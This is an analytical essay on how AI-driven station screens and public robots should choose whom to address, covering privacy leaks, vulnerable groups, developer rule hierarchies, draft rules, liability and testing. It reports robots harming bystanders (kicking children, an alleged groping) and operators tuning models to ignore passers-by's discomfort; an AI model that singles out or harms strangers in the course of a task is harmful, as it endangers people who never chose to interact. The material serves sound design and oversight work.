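The pregnancy greeting would often be wrong even with a very good detector, though it looks considerate and a person might quietly offer the same advice. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 women who pass are pregnant, and the detector finds 18 of them but wrongly picks out 2 per cent of the others. The screen would greet 18 women who were pregnant and about 20 who were not. A sign pointing everyone to the lift would help the pregnant women without singling any of them out.

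### Revealing a guess without speaking

A machine can reveal as much about a stranger by showing an image as by speaking. Herruzo also worked on a projection at the Exploratorium, a museum in San Francisco, that used heat-sensitive cameras to show visitors on a façade at ten times their size, coloured by temperature. People enjoyed it and brought objects to hold up to the cameras. Writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, Herruzo pointed out that such a display could reveal that someone had a fever. It would do so without any software inferring anything about their health.

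A screen that changes its offer for one viewer, as with the advertisement for hearing aids, leaks information more indirectly. Imagine, with invented figures, that it classifies 20 per cent of commuters as over 65. It shows an advertisement for retirement flats to 90 per cent of them and to 10 per cent of everyone else. A bystander who knows this and sees the advertisement appear as a man walks up can work out the chance that the screen has classified him as over 65:

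0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

Before the advertisement appeared, the chance was 20 per cent. Real bystanders won't calculate the probability, but they will notice the change and draw the same conclusion. They learn only how the screen classified him, though many will assume this tells them his actual age.

If the screen showed the advertisement equally often to both groups, bystanders would learn nothing, but the advertiser would gain nothing from the classification. The gain and the leak both come from the difference between 90 per cent and 10 per cent. The operator of a public screen therefore can't remove the leak and keep the full benefit of tailoring to one person, but can reduce both by choosing content for a whole crowd or for the time of day. A small leak may be tolerable when the advertisement is for retirement flats, but probably not when it is for a pregnancy test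 or a debt adviser.

### When inference helps

Some adjustments help people without embarrassing them. A screen that switches to Portuguese may be the only one in the station that a Brazilian visitor can use, and controls that move down are useful to someone in a wheelchair. A ban on all inference would prevent both, which is a good reason not to adopt one.

A machine can identify a stranger's language more reliably from speech than from a face. Gemini identified the language people were speaking almost every time, but when it guessed their country from their faces, it was wrong about one time in six. The smaller models did much worse with faces. One took 70 per cent of the Brazilians for Americans, and another took 68 per cent of the Mexicans for Indians. Even the right country may suggest the wrong language, since people emigrate and many countries have several languages. A screen that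 chooses a language from a man's face may imply that he looks foreign, even if he grew up nearby. If it waits until he speaks, he supplies the information himself and presumably wants an answer in the same language.

The screen can lower its controls in response to the height of the face in front of it, without classifying anyone as disabled. This also helps children and short adults. Bystanders learn nothing new about a wheelchair user, because they can already see the wheelchair. If the screen lowers its controls by mistake, perhaps because someone has bent down to tie a shoelace, the controls move back up a moment later.

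In both cases, the person is already trying to use the machine and needs the change to do so. The machine relies on information that she has supplied or that it can measure directly, and it reveals nothing new to the people around her. She can also undo a mistake without explaining herself. The advertisement for retirement flats and the remark about the commuter's mood each meet almost none of these conditions.

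A screen that enlarged its text for people who looked old would help many of them, but those who didn't need larger text could infer that they looked old. A text-size button that people with poor eyesight could find would let people decide for themselves.

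## People for whom being singled out costs more

A greeting that pleases most people can still frighten or endanger a few. Suppose that of every 1,000 commuters, 990 find the station screen's greeting mildly pleasant and ten find it frightening. If each pleasant reaction scores 1 and each frightened one scores −50, the average is still positive, at about half a point per person, and someone who saw only that average would not know that anyone was frightened.

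The average harm is the same whether it is spread over everyone or falls on the same few people every time. Suppose a screen greets each commuter twice a day, or 440 times in a working year. If every greeting had a one per cent chance of going badly, each commuter would average four or five bad encounters a year. If instead one commuter in a hundred dreaded every greeting, that person would have 440 bad encounters and the rest would have none.

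Research on robots used to largely overlook passers-by, because most of it took place in laboratories with people who had agreed to take part. In *The Forgotten in HRI*, a call for workshop papers on human-robot interaction, Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2020) urged the field to study "incidentally copresent persons", who are near a robot but don't want anything from it. Researchers have since begun to study them, and *Incidental encounters with robots* (2022) draws on more than 300 such encounters in an outdoor public space. According to *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026), most of these people judge the robot from a brief, unplanned encounter that they didn't start. An operator who surveys only the people who used a robot won't hear from anyone who hurried away from it.

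### Children

In November 2025, a humanoid robot performing at a science museum in Xiangyang, China, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safety distance, according to RTP's *Menina de cinco anos perde quatro dentes após ser atingida por robô* (2026). *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) describes a show in Xinjiang where a Unitree G1 doing a spin kick hit a boy who was watching. He was not seriously injured.

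An operator can estimate how close a robot should let a child come:

safe distance = reach of the robot's limbs + distance it travels before stopping + child's running speed × time it needs to notice and stop

Suppose the robot's leg reaches 0.7 metres, and the robot needs half a second and 0.3 metres to stop. If a child runs towards it at 3 metres a second, it has to react while the child is still 2.5 metres away. If it can't interrupt a kick that lasts a full second, the distance rises to 4 metres. The operator can use a running child's speed for everyone, so the robot doesn't have to identify who is a child.

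A line on the floor probably won't keep children back. In the church where Blair and colleagues put their talking head, many children and adults touched its face, even though a plinth stood in front of it. Some children go further. *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* analyses nine children who committed serious abuse, such as kicking and punching a robot, and divides their behaviour into four stages: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. Because all nine reached serious abuse, the model can't show how many children approach a robot without going on to abuse it. But a machine that teases passers-by gives children a reason to tease it back, and one with moving arms could then hurt them.

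Children can't give valid consent to being singled out. A parent could consent for them, but a machine that speaks first has already singled out the child before the parent can answer.

### Older people and people with dementia

The woman the robot frightened in Macau was in her seventies, but one incident can't show that older people in general are more easily frightened. In *Robots in the City*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two AI models answer as 500 invented Koreans and choose which of two pictures of a Seoul street looked safer. When the models answered as people in their twenties or younger, they chose the street with a delivery robot over the same street without one 54 and 51 per cent of the time. When they answered as people of 70 or older, they chose it 26 and 28 per cent of the time.

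These figures are the models' predictions about older people, and they may be wrong. The team also gave the task to 25 real people. When both pictures showed a robot, they chose the humanoid over the delivery robot 24 per cent of the time. The models, answering as people of the same ages and genders, chose it 4 and 7 per cent of the time. An operator who wants to know what older people think of a talking screen will have to ask them.

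Someone with dementia may not understand that the voice in the hall belongs to an AI, or may soon forget it, so telling her once may not be enough. She may also obey an instruction that other people would recognise as part of a game, such as "Step closer", and be separated from the daughter she is travelling with.

### Disabled pedestrians

*I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022) reports interviews with 17 blind and partially sighted people, six of whom had encountered delivery robots on the pavement. Most of the six felt confused and anxious. In San Francisco, a blind man of 79 heard something between bursts of traffic noise, then felt his cane touch a moving box, which he feared would trip him. Others worried that a robot would break their cane or confuse their guide dog. A man with low vision, talking about drones, said it was especially distressing for blind people that "somebody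 else is watching you when you can't be watching them".

All 17 people wanted robots to announce themselves with a distinctive sound. Waiting in silence doesn't work for a blind commuter, because she can't walk up to a screen she doesn't know is there. A quiet, regular tone would let her locate the screen without singling her out. A remark about her coat is much less useful to her. She can't see who is speaking or who has turned to look, and a loud voice may drown out the sounds she uses to find her way.

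Adding sounds would make the hall worse for some other people. The man with low vision also had a hearing disability that made noise painful, and almost every robot vacuum cleaner he had tried was too loud for him. Many autistic people are sensitive to noise too, so a sudden voice could hurt as well as embarrass them. A deaf woman might walk past without knowing that the screen had spoken. If a robot treated this as uncertainty about whether it meant her, as the one in the Japanese mall did when people steered away, it would press her harder while bystanders wondered why she was ignoring it. The interviews did not cover deaf or autistic people as groups, so these risks are inferences from how the machines work.

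Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users, for *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*. All of them worried about competing with robots for space on the pavement. To get round a robot, some would have to go into the road or onto grass, where a wheelchair can sink. Fourteen reacted badly to a picture of several robots on one pavement. They were mostly imagining these encounters, but ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports a real cluster, which formed when several robots leaving their station changed route at the same time.

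A robot that stops can trap a wheelchair user, though engineers often treat stopping as the safe choice. Han and colleagues describe a delivery robot that stopped on a dropped kerb, the ramp between pavement and road, and blocked a wheelchair user who needed it. When she described this online, some people accused her of "whining". Three of the interviewees feared that a robot would stop right in their path, and changing direction in a manual wheelchair takes effort and precision. If a robot halts in front of someone to compliment her coat, she can easily step round it if she can walk, but may struggle to get past if she uses a wheelchair.

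### Women who have experienced street harassment

About 80 per cent of women in 15 countries said they had experienced street harassment in a 2021 survey conducted with Ipsos, according to the campaign group Stop Street Harassment. Most women a machine speaks to have therefore probably had to judge before whether a stranger's remark was harmless. PinkNews reports that Rizzbot asked an onlooker out to dinner and then played the saxophone riff from "Careless Whisper". Many people would laugh, but someone might not if a man had once followed them home after a similar opening.

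A woman's reaction may not show how much being singled out affected her. Fileborn (2023), in *'He just kept going'*, discusses why people harassed in the street may snap back, freeze or ignore it. An operator who counts only angry replies as failures would record that a woman who froze did not mind.

Studies of how women react to robots are small, and their results are mixed. *Gender and Robots* (2022), a literature review, describes an experiment with 12 men and 8 women in which the women rated a robot worse when it looked at them more, while the men rated it better. In another experiment, women let a robot that approached from the front come closer than men did. In the Seoul study of 25 people, women chose a street with a humanoid over one without a robot 24 per cent of the time, and men did so 32 per cent of the time. One of the two AI models reversed this difference, which is another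 reason not to use simulated people to look for harm to a minority.

### People who need to stay unnoticed

A homeless man who shelters in the station all day hears the screen far more than any commuter. If it makes 170 greetings an hour, he hears about 1,360 in eight hours, even if none is meant for him. He can't easily go elsewhere, and if he does leave, the operator may not notice that anything went wrong.

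If a camera singles out a woman without residence papers, she may think it is an official check. She has no safe way to find out, because asking who receives the pictures would draw more attention to her. A sign could name the operator and, if true, say that no authority has access to the pictures, but this would help only if she believed it.

For a woman hiding from a violent partner, the greatest danger is a video of the encounter, which could show him her face, her coat and the station she passes through at half past eight. She could refuse if the operator asked her permission to publish its recording, but she can't stop bystanders from posting theirs. The operator can limit that risk only by not drawing a crowd to her.

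Camera footage cannot reliably show that someone is undocumented or in hiding. A system that could recognise a woman in hiding would endanger her, because anyone who obtained its records could use them to find her.

### Whether to recognise vulnerable people

A machine seems to need to recognise vulnerable people to spare them from being singled out, but inferring that a stranger is blind, homeless or has dementia is sensitive and can itself expose her.

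Some disabled people want machines to recognise them. The man whose cane touched the delivery robot hoped that autonomous vehicles would identify blind people, old people, wheelchair users and people with guide dogs. Several of Han's interviewees would also be reassured if a robot showed it had detected their wheelchair, though they doubted it could cope with the variety of mobility aids. However, they were thinking of machines that might run into them, and avoiding a collision justifies much more intrusive sensing than sparing someone a joke.

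One answer to the dilemma is to *detect and exempt*, which means the machine tries to detect who is vulnerable and doesn't speak to them first. Many false alarms are acceptable under this policy, because a person wrongly exempted loses only a greeting. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 commuters are blind, and a detector flags both of them along with 5 per cent of the others. About 50 sighted people would miss a greeting, and few would mind.

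The exemption can still give people away. If the screen greets nine in ten of the other commuters and falls silent when one woman passes, a bystander who knows the policy can work out the chance that she is blind. To keep the sum simple, suppose now that the detector makes no mistakes:

0.002 / (0.002 + 0.998 × 0.1) = 0.02

That is ten times the chance before she passed, though still low. If the screen greets only one commuter in ten, most people pass without a greeting, so a bystander learns almost nothing about her when it doesn't greet her. Another risk is that an operator who built the classifier to leave old or disabled people alone could later use it to find them. EU law bans the most harmful ways of exploiting them, but a machine that never classifies people this way can't be misused to find them.

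The other answer is a *gentle default*, in which the machine treats everybody as if they might be vulnerable. It speaks quietly, keeps its distance, says one harmless thing and stops unless the person replies. This also protects people whose reasons for wanting to be left alone are invisible. But it makes the machine duller, and no single default suits both a blind commuter who needs a sound and a man who can't bear noise.

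| Person | Detect and exempt | Gentle default |
|---|---|---|
| A child | The machine stays silent if it guesses the age correctly, but may tease a child who looks older | The machine may greet the child before a parent can object, but it doesn't tease and its limbs stop at a safe distance |
| A blind commuter | The machine spares her a disembodied voice, but she may never learn that it could help her | A quiet tone tells her where the machine is, though its greeting may still startle her |
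| An adult mistaken for a child | The machine ignores her or asks where her parents are | The machine treats her like everyone else |

The gentle default works better for the adult, and for the child whose age the machine gets wrong, but its main weakness is that it still speaks to children. An operator could fix much of this by measuring height instead of guessing age, and setting the screen never to speak first to anyone whose head is less than 1.4 metres from the ground. That would spare most young children, and short adults would miss only a greeting, as long as the screen still answered anybody who spoke to it. But the screen would also not speak first to most people in wheelchairs, which is harmless if it tells jokes but not if it offers directions to the lift.

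The blind commuter may be better served by her phone. One of the blind interviewees wanted a phone app that would announce nearby drones and what they were doing. A screen could similarly broadcast a short signal with its location and what it offers, and the phones of people who had asked for such messages could read it aloud through their earphones. She would learn about the screen without giving it any information about herself, and the man who can't bear noise would hear nothing.

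### When a machine never picks some people

A machine that leaves disabled or older people alone may also deprive them of something they want. Twelve of the 15 people Han and colleagues interviewed were interested in using delivery robots, and one wanted a robot that passed close by to say "excuse me", as another pedestrian would. The exclusion could happen unintentionally, through a height rule or software that misses wheelchair users because it can't detect their legs.

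An operator can look for skewed selection by comparing how often the machine addresses different groups:

selection ratio = share of the group that the machine addresses / share of everyone else that it addresses

Suppose 10,000 people cross the hall in a week, 100 of them in wheelchairs. The screen addresses 2 per cent of the wheelchair users and 10 per cent of everyone else, a ratio of 0.2. If the screen were equally likely to pick anyone, it would address two or fewer wheelchair users in only about one week in 500, so the operator should look for a cause. But if only 20 wheelchair users had passed, the screen would address none of them in about one week in eight by chance alone, so an operator may need months of counts for small groups.

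The counts shouldn't come from the machine's own log. If the software fails to detect some wheelchair users, they will be missing from both the total and the list of people it addressed, and the ratio will look better than it is. Observers could keep a tally by hand without taking pictures. They would miss disabilities that don't show, so the operator could also ask volunteers to describe their own disabilities, walk through the hall, and report whether the screen spoke to them.

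A ratio of 1 isn't always fair either. If the screen offers help, the operator should compare how often people in each group who wanted help were offered it, because a group that needs help twice as often should receive more offers. If it tells jokes, it matters more to compare how often it bothers people in each group who wanted to be left alone. A comedy robot whose operator looks for strong reactions could easily pick nervous people too often, and a ratio well above 1 would be a warning sign. The operator should also compare what the machine says to each group, since it could greet old and young people equally often but make jokes about age only to the old.

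## How the behaviour could be written down as rules

An operator who wants a screen to leave nervous people alone, or to keep quiet about pregnancies, has to turn those wishes into instructions. A *behaviour specification* is a written statement of what an AI system should do and in what order of priority, and people can check the system's conduct against it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish such documents for their models. A station operator who builds a talking screen on one of those models inherits the developer's rules and can add to them only within the limits the developer sets.

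### Strangers in the developers' rules

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the company's Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Of the five values it is built on, care is the most directly relevant to passers-by. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as considering the situation of anyone the model's actions affect, following applicable social and professional norms, and producing dependable work. A screen that talks about the commuter in the red coat certainly affects her. But there is no settled norm yet for how a screen should greet a stranger, so a model has to borrow one, perhaps from shop assistants or stand-up comedians.

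OpenAI is more definite about whose instructions count. An earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025) puts *root* rules first, and nobody can override them. Below them come OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from *developers*, who build applications on the model, then users' instructions, and finally guidelines that the context can override. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the 2026 version with an older one and found this order fundamentally unchanged. The station operator, or whoever writes the screen's software, is the developer. The commuter has no rank before she speaks and may not gain one by speaking.

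Suppose a stranger raises her palm at the screen. The model receives this as part of a picture, and pictures have no authority as instructions. If she says "leave me alone", her words have a user's authority if the software passes them on as a user's message, but they are only data if it passes on a transcript of everything the microphone picked up. The operator can choose to fix this by adding one sentence that tells the model to obey anyone who asks it to stop.

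OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users to be less competitive. That argument is reasonable for customers, who can switch to another app, but it doesn't apply to the commuter, who isn't a customer and can't choose a different screen on the way to her platform.

Two changes in the 2026 version affect the commuter in opposite ways. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information when it explains what root rules are for. This might stop a model from announcing that she is pregnant. It's less clear that a guess about her mood counts as private, and the colour of her coat doesn't. OpenAI also moved its principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, where it can be explicitly overridden. If her embarrassment counts as a side effect of entertaining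 the hall, an operator may be able to tell the model to disregard her embarrassment.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) deals with outsiders more directly. Under it, Claude, Anthropic's model, acts for its *principals* (Anthropic, operators and users) but should also care about the wellbeing of other humans in the conversation. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. In the station, it would work for the operator while being considerate to the commuter. But the other negotiator has already joined a conversation, and the difficulty with the commuter is whether Claude should start one.

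Claude should generally follow an operator's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, but it should give the operator less benefit of the doubt the more harm the instructions could do. An instruction to greet people cheerfully would easily meet this standard. An instruction to "pick nervous people, because they react best" also has a business reason, but the likely harm is much greater. Askell and colleagues also list protections for users that operators can't override, but these don't cover someone who walks past in silence, because that person is not a user.

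Askell and colleagues want Claude to be warier of instructions that loosen its behaviour than of instructions that make it more cautious. By that reasoning, Claude should go quiet for almost anyone who asks it to stop.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*), and Askell and colleagues admit much the same about Claude.

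### Rules written for robots

Google DeepMind's *AutoRT* (2024), a system for setting tasks for a fleet of robots, included a *robot constitution*, a list of rules that a language model applies when it decides which tasks are acceptable. One rule prohibited tasks involving humans or animals. That rule would settle the commuter's case, but it would also prevent a greeting robot from doing its job.

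*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate such rules automatically, using data that included hospital injury reports. The method also amends rules to make them more nuanced. A rule for the station would need this, because an AI that followed "never speak first" would not tell a man that he was leaving his bag behind. But embarrassment rarely sends people to hospital, so injury reports are of little use for writing rules about it.

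Safety standards also tend to focus on physical harm. ISO 13482 (2014), the international standard for personal care robots, is mainly about hazards such as collisions. The robot in Macau stopped short of the woman and never touched her, so it would have passed a collision test.

China is planning rules that go further. Hoje Macau's *Pequim prepara limites ao “acompanhamento emocional excessivo” de robôs humanoides* (2026) reports that the industry ministry published a plan in December for nine mandatory standards on humanoid robots. One covers ethics, but it is not yet in force because its drafters have 18 months to write it. It would require robots to disclose their identity when switched on and to have a button that immediately turns off emotional interaction. It would also require explicit consent before physical contact in "intimate interactions", and informed consent for data collection.

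Most of this protects the person who owns or uses the robot. A stranger who meets it in the street misses the disclosure made when its owner switched it on. She might not know about the button, and would have to walk up to the robot to press it. The rule on contact could help her more, if the drafters count unwanted touching by a robot as an intimate interaction. The plan's automatic privacy protection is for private spaces, so it wouldn't cover a station hall.

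### Attention against discomfort

These documents mostly do not resolve the conflict between an operator who wants to attract attention and a commuter who may want to be left alone. A specification can deal in two ways with *unwanted calls*, which are remarks to people who did not want to be addressed.

The first is a *weighted sum*, in which discomfort counts against benefits. The screen makes whichever calls give the highest value of:

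A + B − *w* × D

A is the attention the operator gets, B is the benefit to people who welcome a call, D is the discomfort of people who don't, and *w* is the weight given to that discomfort. The robot in the office entrance learned from roughly this kind of reward.

The second is a *hard limit*, which caps unwanted calls and lets the operator optimise below the cap:

highest value of A + B, provided that U ≤ L

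Here U is the number of unwanted calls in a day and L is the most that the rules allow.

The detector in the base-rate example picks out 27 willing people and 97 unwilling ones in every 1,000. Suppose every call counts as one point of attention for the operator, every welcome call as one point of benefit and every unwanted call as one point of discomfort. For the commuters alone, the total is 27 − 97 = −70, so the screen should stay silent. Adding the operator's 124 points raises the total to 54. The operator's interest alone therefore reverses the answer, and because the detector can't tell the 124 people apart, the screen should now greet all of them.

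If *w* is 2 instead of 1, the total falls to −43 and the screen goes silent again. So a setting that nobody in the hall can see determines whether the screen makes 97 unwanted calls per 1,000 people or none.

Suppose the hard limit is 20 unwanted greetings a day. The screen can't detect which people minded, but with this detector about 78 per cent of greetings are unwanted, so it should stop after about 26.

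| People crossing in a day | Weighted sum with *w* = 1 | Hard limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 unwanted, 3 welcome | 10 unwanted, 3 welcome |
| 1,000 | 97 unwanted, 27 welcome | 20 unwanted, 6 welcome |
| 10,000 | 970 unwanted, 270 welcome | 20 unwanted, 6 welcome |
| 50,000 | 4,850 unwanted, 1,350 welcome | 20 unwanted, 6 welcome |

The two rules give the same results in a nearly empty hall, but their results diverge as it fills. In the busiest hall, the limit prevents more than 1,300 welcome greetings that the weighted sum would allow, which is a fair objection to the limit. The loss would be serious if the screen were telling people about cancelled trains, but it matters much less for remarks about coats.

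The operator can also recover many of those greetings by choosing people better. Among people who had already stopped and turned to the screen, the same detector picked out six willing people for every unwilling one, so allowing 20 unwanted calls would also allow 120 welcome ones. Under the weighted sum, the operator could raise its score just by putting the screen somewhere busier.

The limit treats a call that briefly irritates someone the same as one that causes a panic attack, so the operator should still use a weighted sum to choose among the calls it permits. It also doesn't stop the same person from getting several unwanted calls. A limit of one call per person per week would help a commuter who dreads the screen and passes it twice a day, but the screen would have to recognise her face to apply it.

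A limit could instead be a share of passers-by, such as 2 in every 1,000. Each person's risk would then be the same in every station, but the hall with 50,000 people would have 100 unwanted calls a day.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, but they favour rules when mistakes would do serious harm, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. An unwanted greeting rarely does serious harm, but the other two reasons apply, because software is poor at telling who wants to be approached and the operator gains by lowering *w*. The hard limit is the better rule for a screen whose remarks nobody needs.

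### A draft for the station screen

The draft rules below are ranked, so the higher one takes priority if two conflict. "Yes" means a person holding any of the four views could accept the rule in a station hall. Some of the artworks would still break a rule marked "Yes". For example, people targeted by ACCESS could not escape it, and Susan Collins's talking mouth hid who was speaking.

| | Rule | Do all four views accept it? |
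|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call out once to anyone who is in danger or leaving something important behind. | Yes, though the waiting view treats it as an exception |
| 2 | Stop when the person says no, raises a palm, turns away or walks off, and leave them alone while they remain in view. | Yes |
| 3 | Never work out who someone is or recognise them on a later visit. | Yes |
| 4 | Explain on a sign at every entrance, and to anyone who asks, that the voice is an AI and who runs it. | Yes |
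| 5 | Publish no recording without the agreement of everyone recognisable in it. | Yes |
| 6 | Otherwise, speak first only to someone who has stopped within two metres and faced the screen for three seconds, and whose head is at least 1.4 metres from the ground. | No. A considerate stranger would also speak to some people who are walking, and a comedian might pick anyone |
| 7 | Brighten the picture silently, and speak only if the person still faces the screen two seconds later. | No. The warning weakens the surprise that some art needs |
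| 8 | Say one sentence at the volume of a normal conversation, then wait for an answer. | No. A comedian wants the crowd to hear |
| 9 | Offer help, or mention something the person is wearing or carrying that implies nothing about religion, money or health. | No. The anonymity view allows tailoring by age and gender, and comedy may use any guess |
| 10 | Make at most 140 greetings a day. | No. Only the waiting view has an obvious reason to want so few |
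| 11 | Delete pictures and sound at once. Keep hourly totals, and a log of whether software or a person produced each remark. | No. Some comedy depends on footage |

Rule 1 comes before rule 2 because someone leaving a bag behind is always walking away. The 140 greetings in rule 10 are the sum of the 120 welcome and 20 unwanted ones calculated above, and the operator should change the number when surveys give a better estimate. The height limit in rule 6 also excludes most wheelchair users, so the screen needs a help button they can reach and must answer anyone who speaks to it.

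Ordinary software should measure three seconds, limit the volume, count greetings and delete pictures, because it does these things much more reliably than an AI model. The model should handle what needs judgement, such as composing a harmless remark or recognising that "not now, love" is a refusal.

The operator may choose the language, the hours and the subjects, and may tighten rules 2 to 11 without asking anyone, for example by making the voice quieter or allowing fewer greetings. The operator should get the station owner's agreement before loosening rules 6 to 11, and should never loosen rules 1 to 5.

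An operator that writes these restrictions into the model's instructions can delete them the next day. In OpenAI's ordering of instructions, only OpenAI can write rules that rank above the developer's, and here the operator is the developer. The station's owner could enforce the restrictions instead by controlling the computer that counts greetings, limits the volume and deletes the pictures. The operator's model would then supply only the words.

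### One encounter at half past eight

Mowshowitz complains that in many of OpenAI's new examples, several reasons all point to the same answer, so the examples don't show what the company wants in difficult cases. A useful example for the station should therefore be one where the answer is hard to decide.

The commuter in the red coat enters the hall and passes the sign without reading it. She is walking and hasn't dropped anything, so the screen does nothing. She then stops a metre and a half in front of it to read the departure board above. The software uses the direction of her head, so after three seconds it counts her as facing the screen, and the picture brightens. Two seconds later she is still looking for her platform, so the screen says, "Good morning. That is a very red coat." She glances at it, doesn't answer and walks off. The screen says nothing more, adds one to its count of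 greetings for the hour and keeps no picture of her.

The screen followed every rule and still made an unwanted call, but the rules limited it to one quiet sentence, heard by a few people, about something they could already see. The operator could ask the commuter about it later and might learn that the departure board was causing mistakes. In that case, moving the screen to another wall would prevent more of them than rewriting rule 6.

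A person standing beside the screen would probably have noticed that she was looking at the board. Someone who holds the waiting view could use this case to argue for a button instead of a three-second rule.

### The Cologne robot

The draft assumes that software chooses the target. In the Cologne case of October 2026, a person may have done so.

Police say that on the night of 10 to 11 October a humanoid robot touched the buttocks of a 16-year-old girl and made thrusting movements towards her. Its suspected owner, aged 16, and a 19-year-old companion allegedly filmed this and streamed it with commentary. ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026), an Associated Press story from 13 October, reports that both were suspects but neither had been charged. Officers found the robot in the boot of a vehicle and seized it along with the suspects' phones.

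Investigators had not established who or what controlled the robot. The Associated Press describes it as "controlled by two young men", but a police spokesman says in the same story that investigators were still examining whether its movements were preprogrammed or controlled in real time. A day later, CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police* (2026) reported that investigators were still trying to find out whether the young men had controlled it deliberately.

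After looking through the group's videos for *There's Nothing Mysterious or Unusual About the Viral German Sexual Harassment Robot*, Koebler (2026) was certain that the owner or a friend had used the robot to grab the girl, and identified it as a Unitree R1, which costs between 4,900 and 5,900 dollars. This is plausible, but it is a journalist's reconstruction and not a police finding.

Videos described by the Associated Press show two young men escorting the robot towards a group of women, where it bumps into one and hugs others. One of the men repeatedly shouts at the robot and pulls it back after it makes sexual gestures, and people nearby laugh. The shouting makes the robot seem to be misbehaving on its own, whether or not it was.

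If somebody was steering the robot live, a language model's rules did not affect the decision to touch the girl. If the robot was running a stored routine, somebody probably still chose to start it near a group of women. In either case, a better specification for a language model would not have protected her, because a person can move the robot's body without using the model.

### Limits that bind whoever is steering

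A limit in the robot's low-level controls would apply to every command, wherever it came from. The controls could, for example, stop an arm from extending when a sensor detects a person within half a metre. Such a limit could have prevented the alleged touching if the owner couldn't switch it off. It would also prevent handshakes and hugs, which some people want, so manufacturers would face pressure to provide an override.

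The same limit would have done nothing for the woman in Macau, and it wouldn't prevent sexual gestures from a metre away either.

The controls could also keep a record, which the owner can't edit, of whether each movement came from a model, a stored routine or a remote control. The record needs no pictures and could have quickly settled the main question in Cologne. Manufacturers have to build in both measures. According to Hoje Macau, Unitree is among the companies helping to draft the Chinese ethics standard.

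Cities could require a permit for any machine that approaches people in public. The permit could name an operator, set where and when the machine may operate, and require insurance and a person present with a stop switch. The two Macau legislators asked for much of this after the incident in Patane. The requirement could help even against people who want to harass strangers and won't apply for a permit, because police could stop an unlicensed robot without having to prove what anyone intended. Koebler reports that the group in Cologne had been filming people's reactions to the robot for at least a few weeks. Under a permit rule, police could have stopped the robot on its first evening.

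Permits would also burden artists and researchers who have done nothing wrong. A city could reduce that burden by exempting machines that wait for people to approach them, which would give operators a reason to build such machines.

When a machine harms someone, the law has to decide who pays. Operators accept responsibility for appropriate use when they agree to Anthropic's usage policies. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, reports that an update effective from 12 November 2026 tightens the rules on surveillance and AI-controlled hardware. But the commuter isn't a party to the agreement between Anthropic and the operator.

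A simple rule for physical contact would make the operator liable for whatever the robot does to a bystander, whether the movement came from an AI model, a scripted routine or a person with a joystick. Operators would then gain nothing by leaving it unclear who was in control, as Rizzbot's owner has done. The rule would be strict but fair, since hardly any operator needs to touch strangers without asking. It would also have to require insurance, because some robot owners, such as teenagers, may be unable to pay the damages.

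The same rule would be too harsh for speech, because a harmless remark can upset someone for reasons no operator could have known. A court could ask instead whether the operator had published a reasonable specification and kept to it. An operator that had written nothing down would struggle to show that an insulting remark was a malfunction.

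## How the behaviour could be tested

An operator can use pictures and text to test cheaply whether a talking screen follows its rules, without involving strangers. Finding out whether people mind the screen even when it follows them takes volunteers and eventually passers-by. The operator should test in that order to catch some faults before they embarrass anyone.

### What to count

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
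|---|---|---|
| Unwanted calls per hundred passers-by | 100 × greetings to people who did not want one / everyone who passed within reach | A screen that hardly speaks scores well even if nobody likes what it says |
| Time to withdraw | Seconds from the first sign of refusal to the last word or movement aimed at the person | An average hides the few cases where the machine carried on |
| Remarks by grade | Share of remarks that are visible, guessed or sensitive | One sensitive remark can do more harm than a hundred about coats |
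| Selection rate by group | Share of each group that the machine addresses | Equal rates can be unfair if one group wants help more often |
| Complaints | Complaints per 10,000 greetings | Most people who are upset never complain |

The screen can't detect who minded being greeted, so the operator has to estimate the number of unwanted greetings from interviews. Suppose the screen greets 140 of 10,000 passers-by, and one in seven of those interviewed would rather it hadn't. That makes about 20 unwanted greetings, or 0.2 per hundred passers-by. The operator should also report that 14 per cent of greetings were unwanted, because a machine can lower the rate per passer-by just by speaking less, as the robot in the office entrance did.

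Complaints need scaling up. If one upset person in 50 complains, four complaints stand for about 200 upset people.

Counting the people who stop or laugh is a poor test, though operators will be tempted to use it because a camera can do it. People may stop because a voice startled them, because the person in front stopped, or because walking on seems rude. The Osaka robot that pretended to be in trouble stopped more people than the one that greeted them honestly. Laughter can cover embarrassment, and the woman in Mannheim laughed before she felt sick. An operator who adjusts the screen to raise either number may make it better at startling people.

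### Paired scenes

In a paired-scene test, a model gets two versions of a picture that differ in one trait. In one version, a woman in a red coat has stopped in the station hall and is facing the screen. In the other, the same woman wears a headscarf, has darker skin, is thirty years older or sits in a wheelchair. The operator records whether the model would greet her in each version and what it would say. People then grade the remarks without knowing which version produced them.

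Suppose an operator runs 200 pairs in which the woman stands in one version and uses a wheelchair in the other.

| | Greets the wheelchair user | Ignores the wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|
| Greets the standing woman | 120 | 24 |
| Ignores the standing woman | 6 | 50 |

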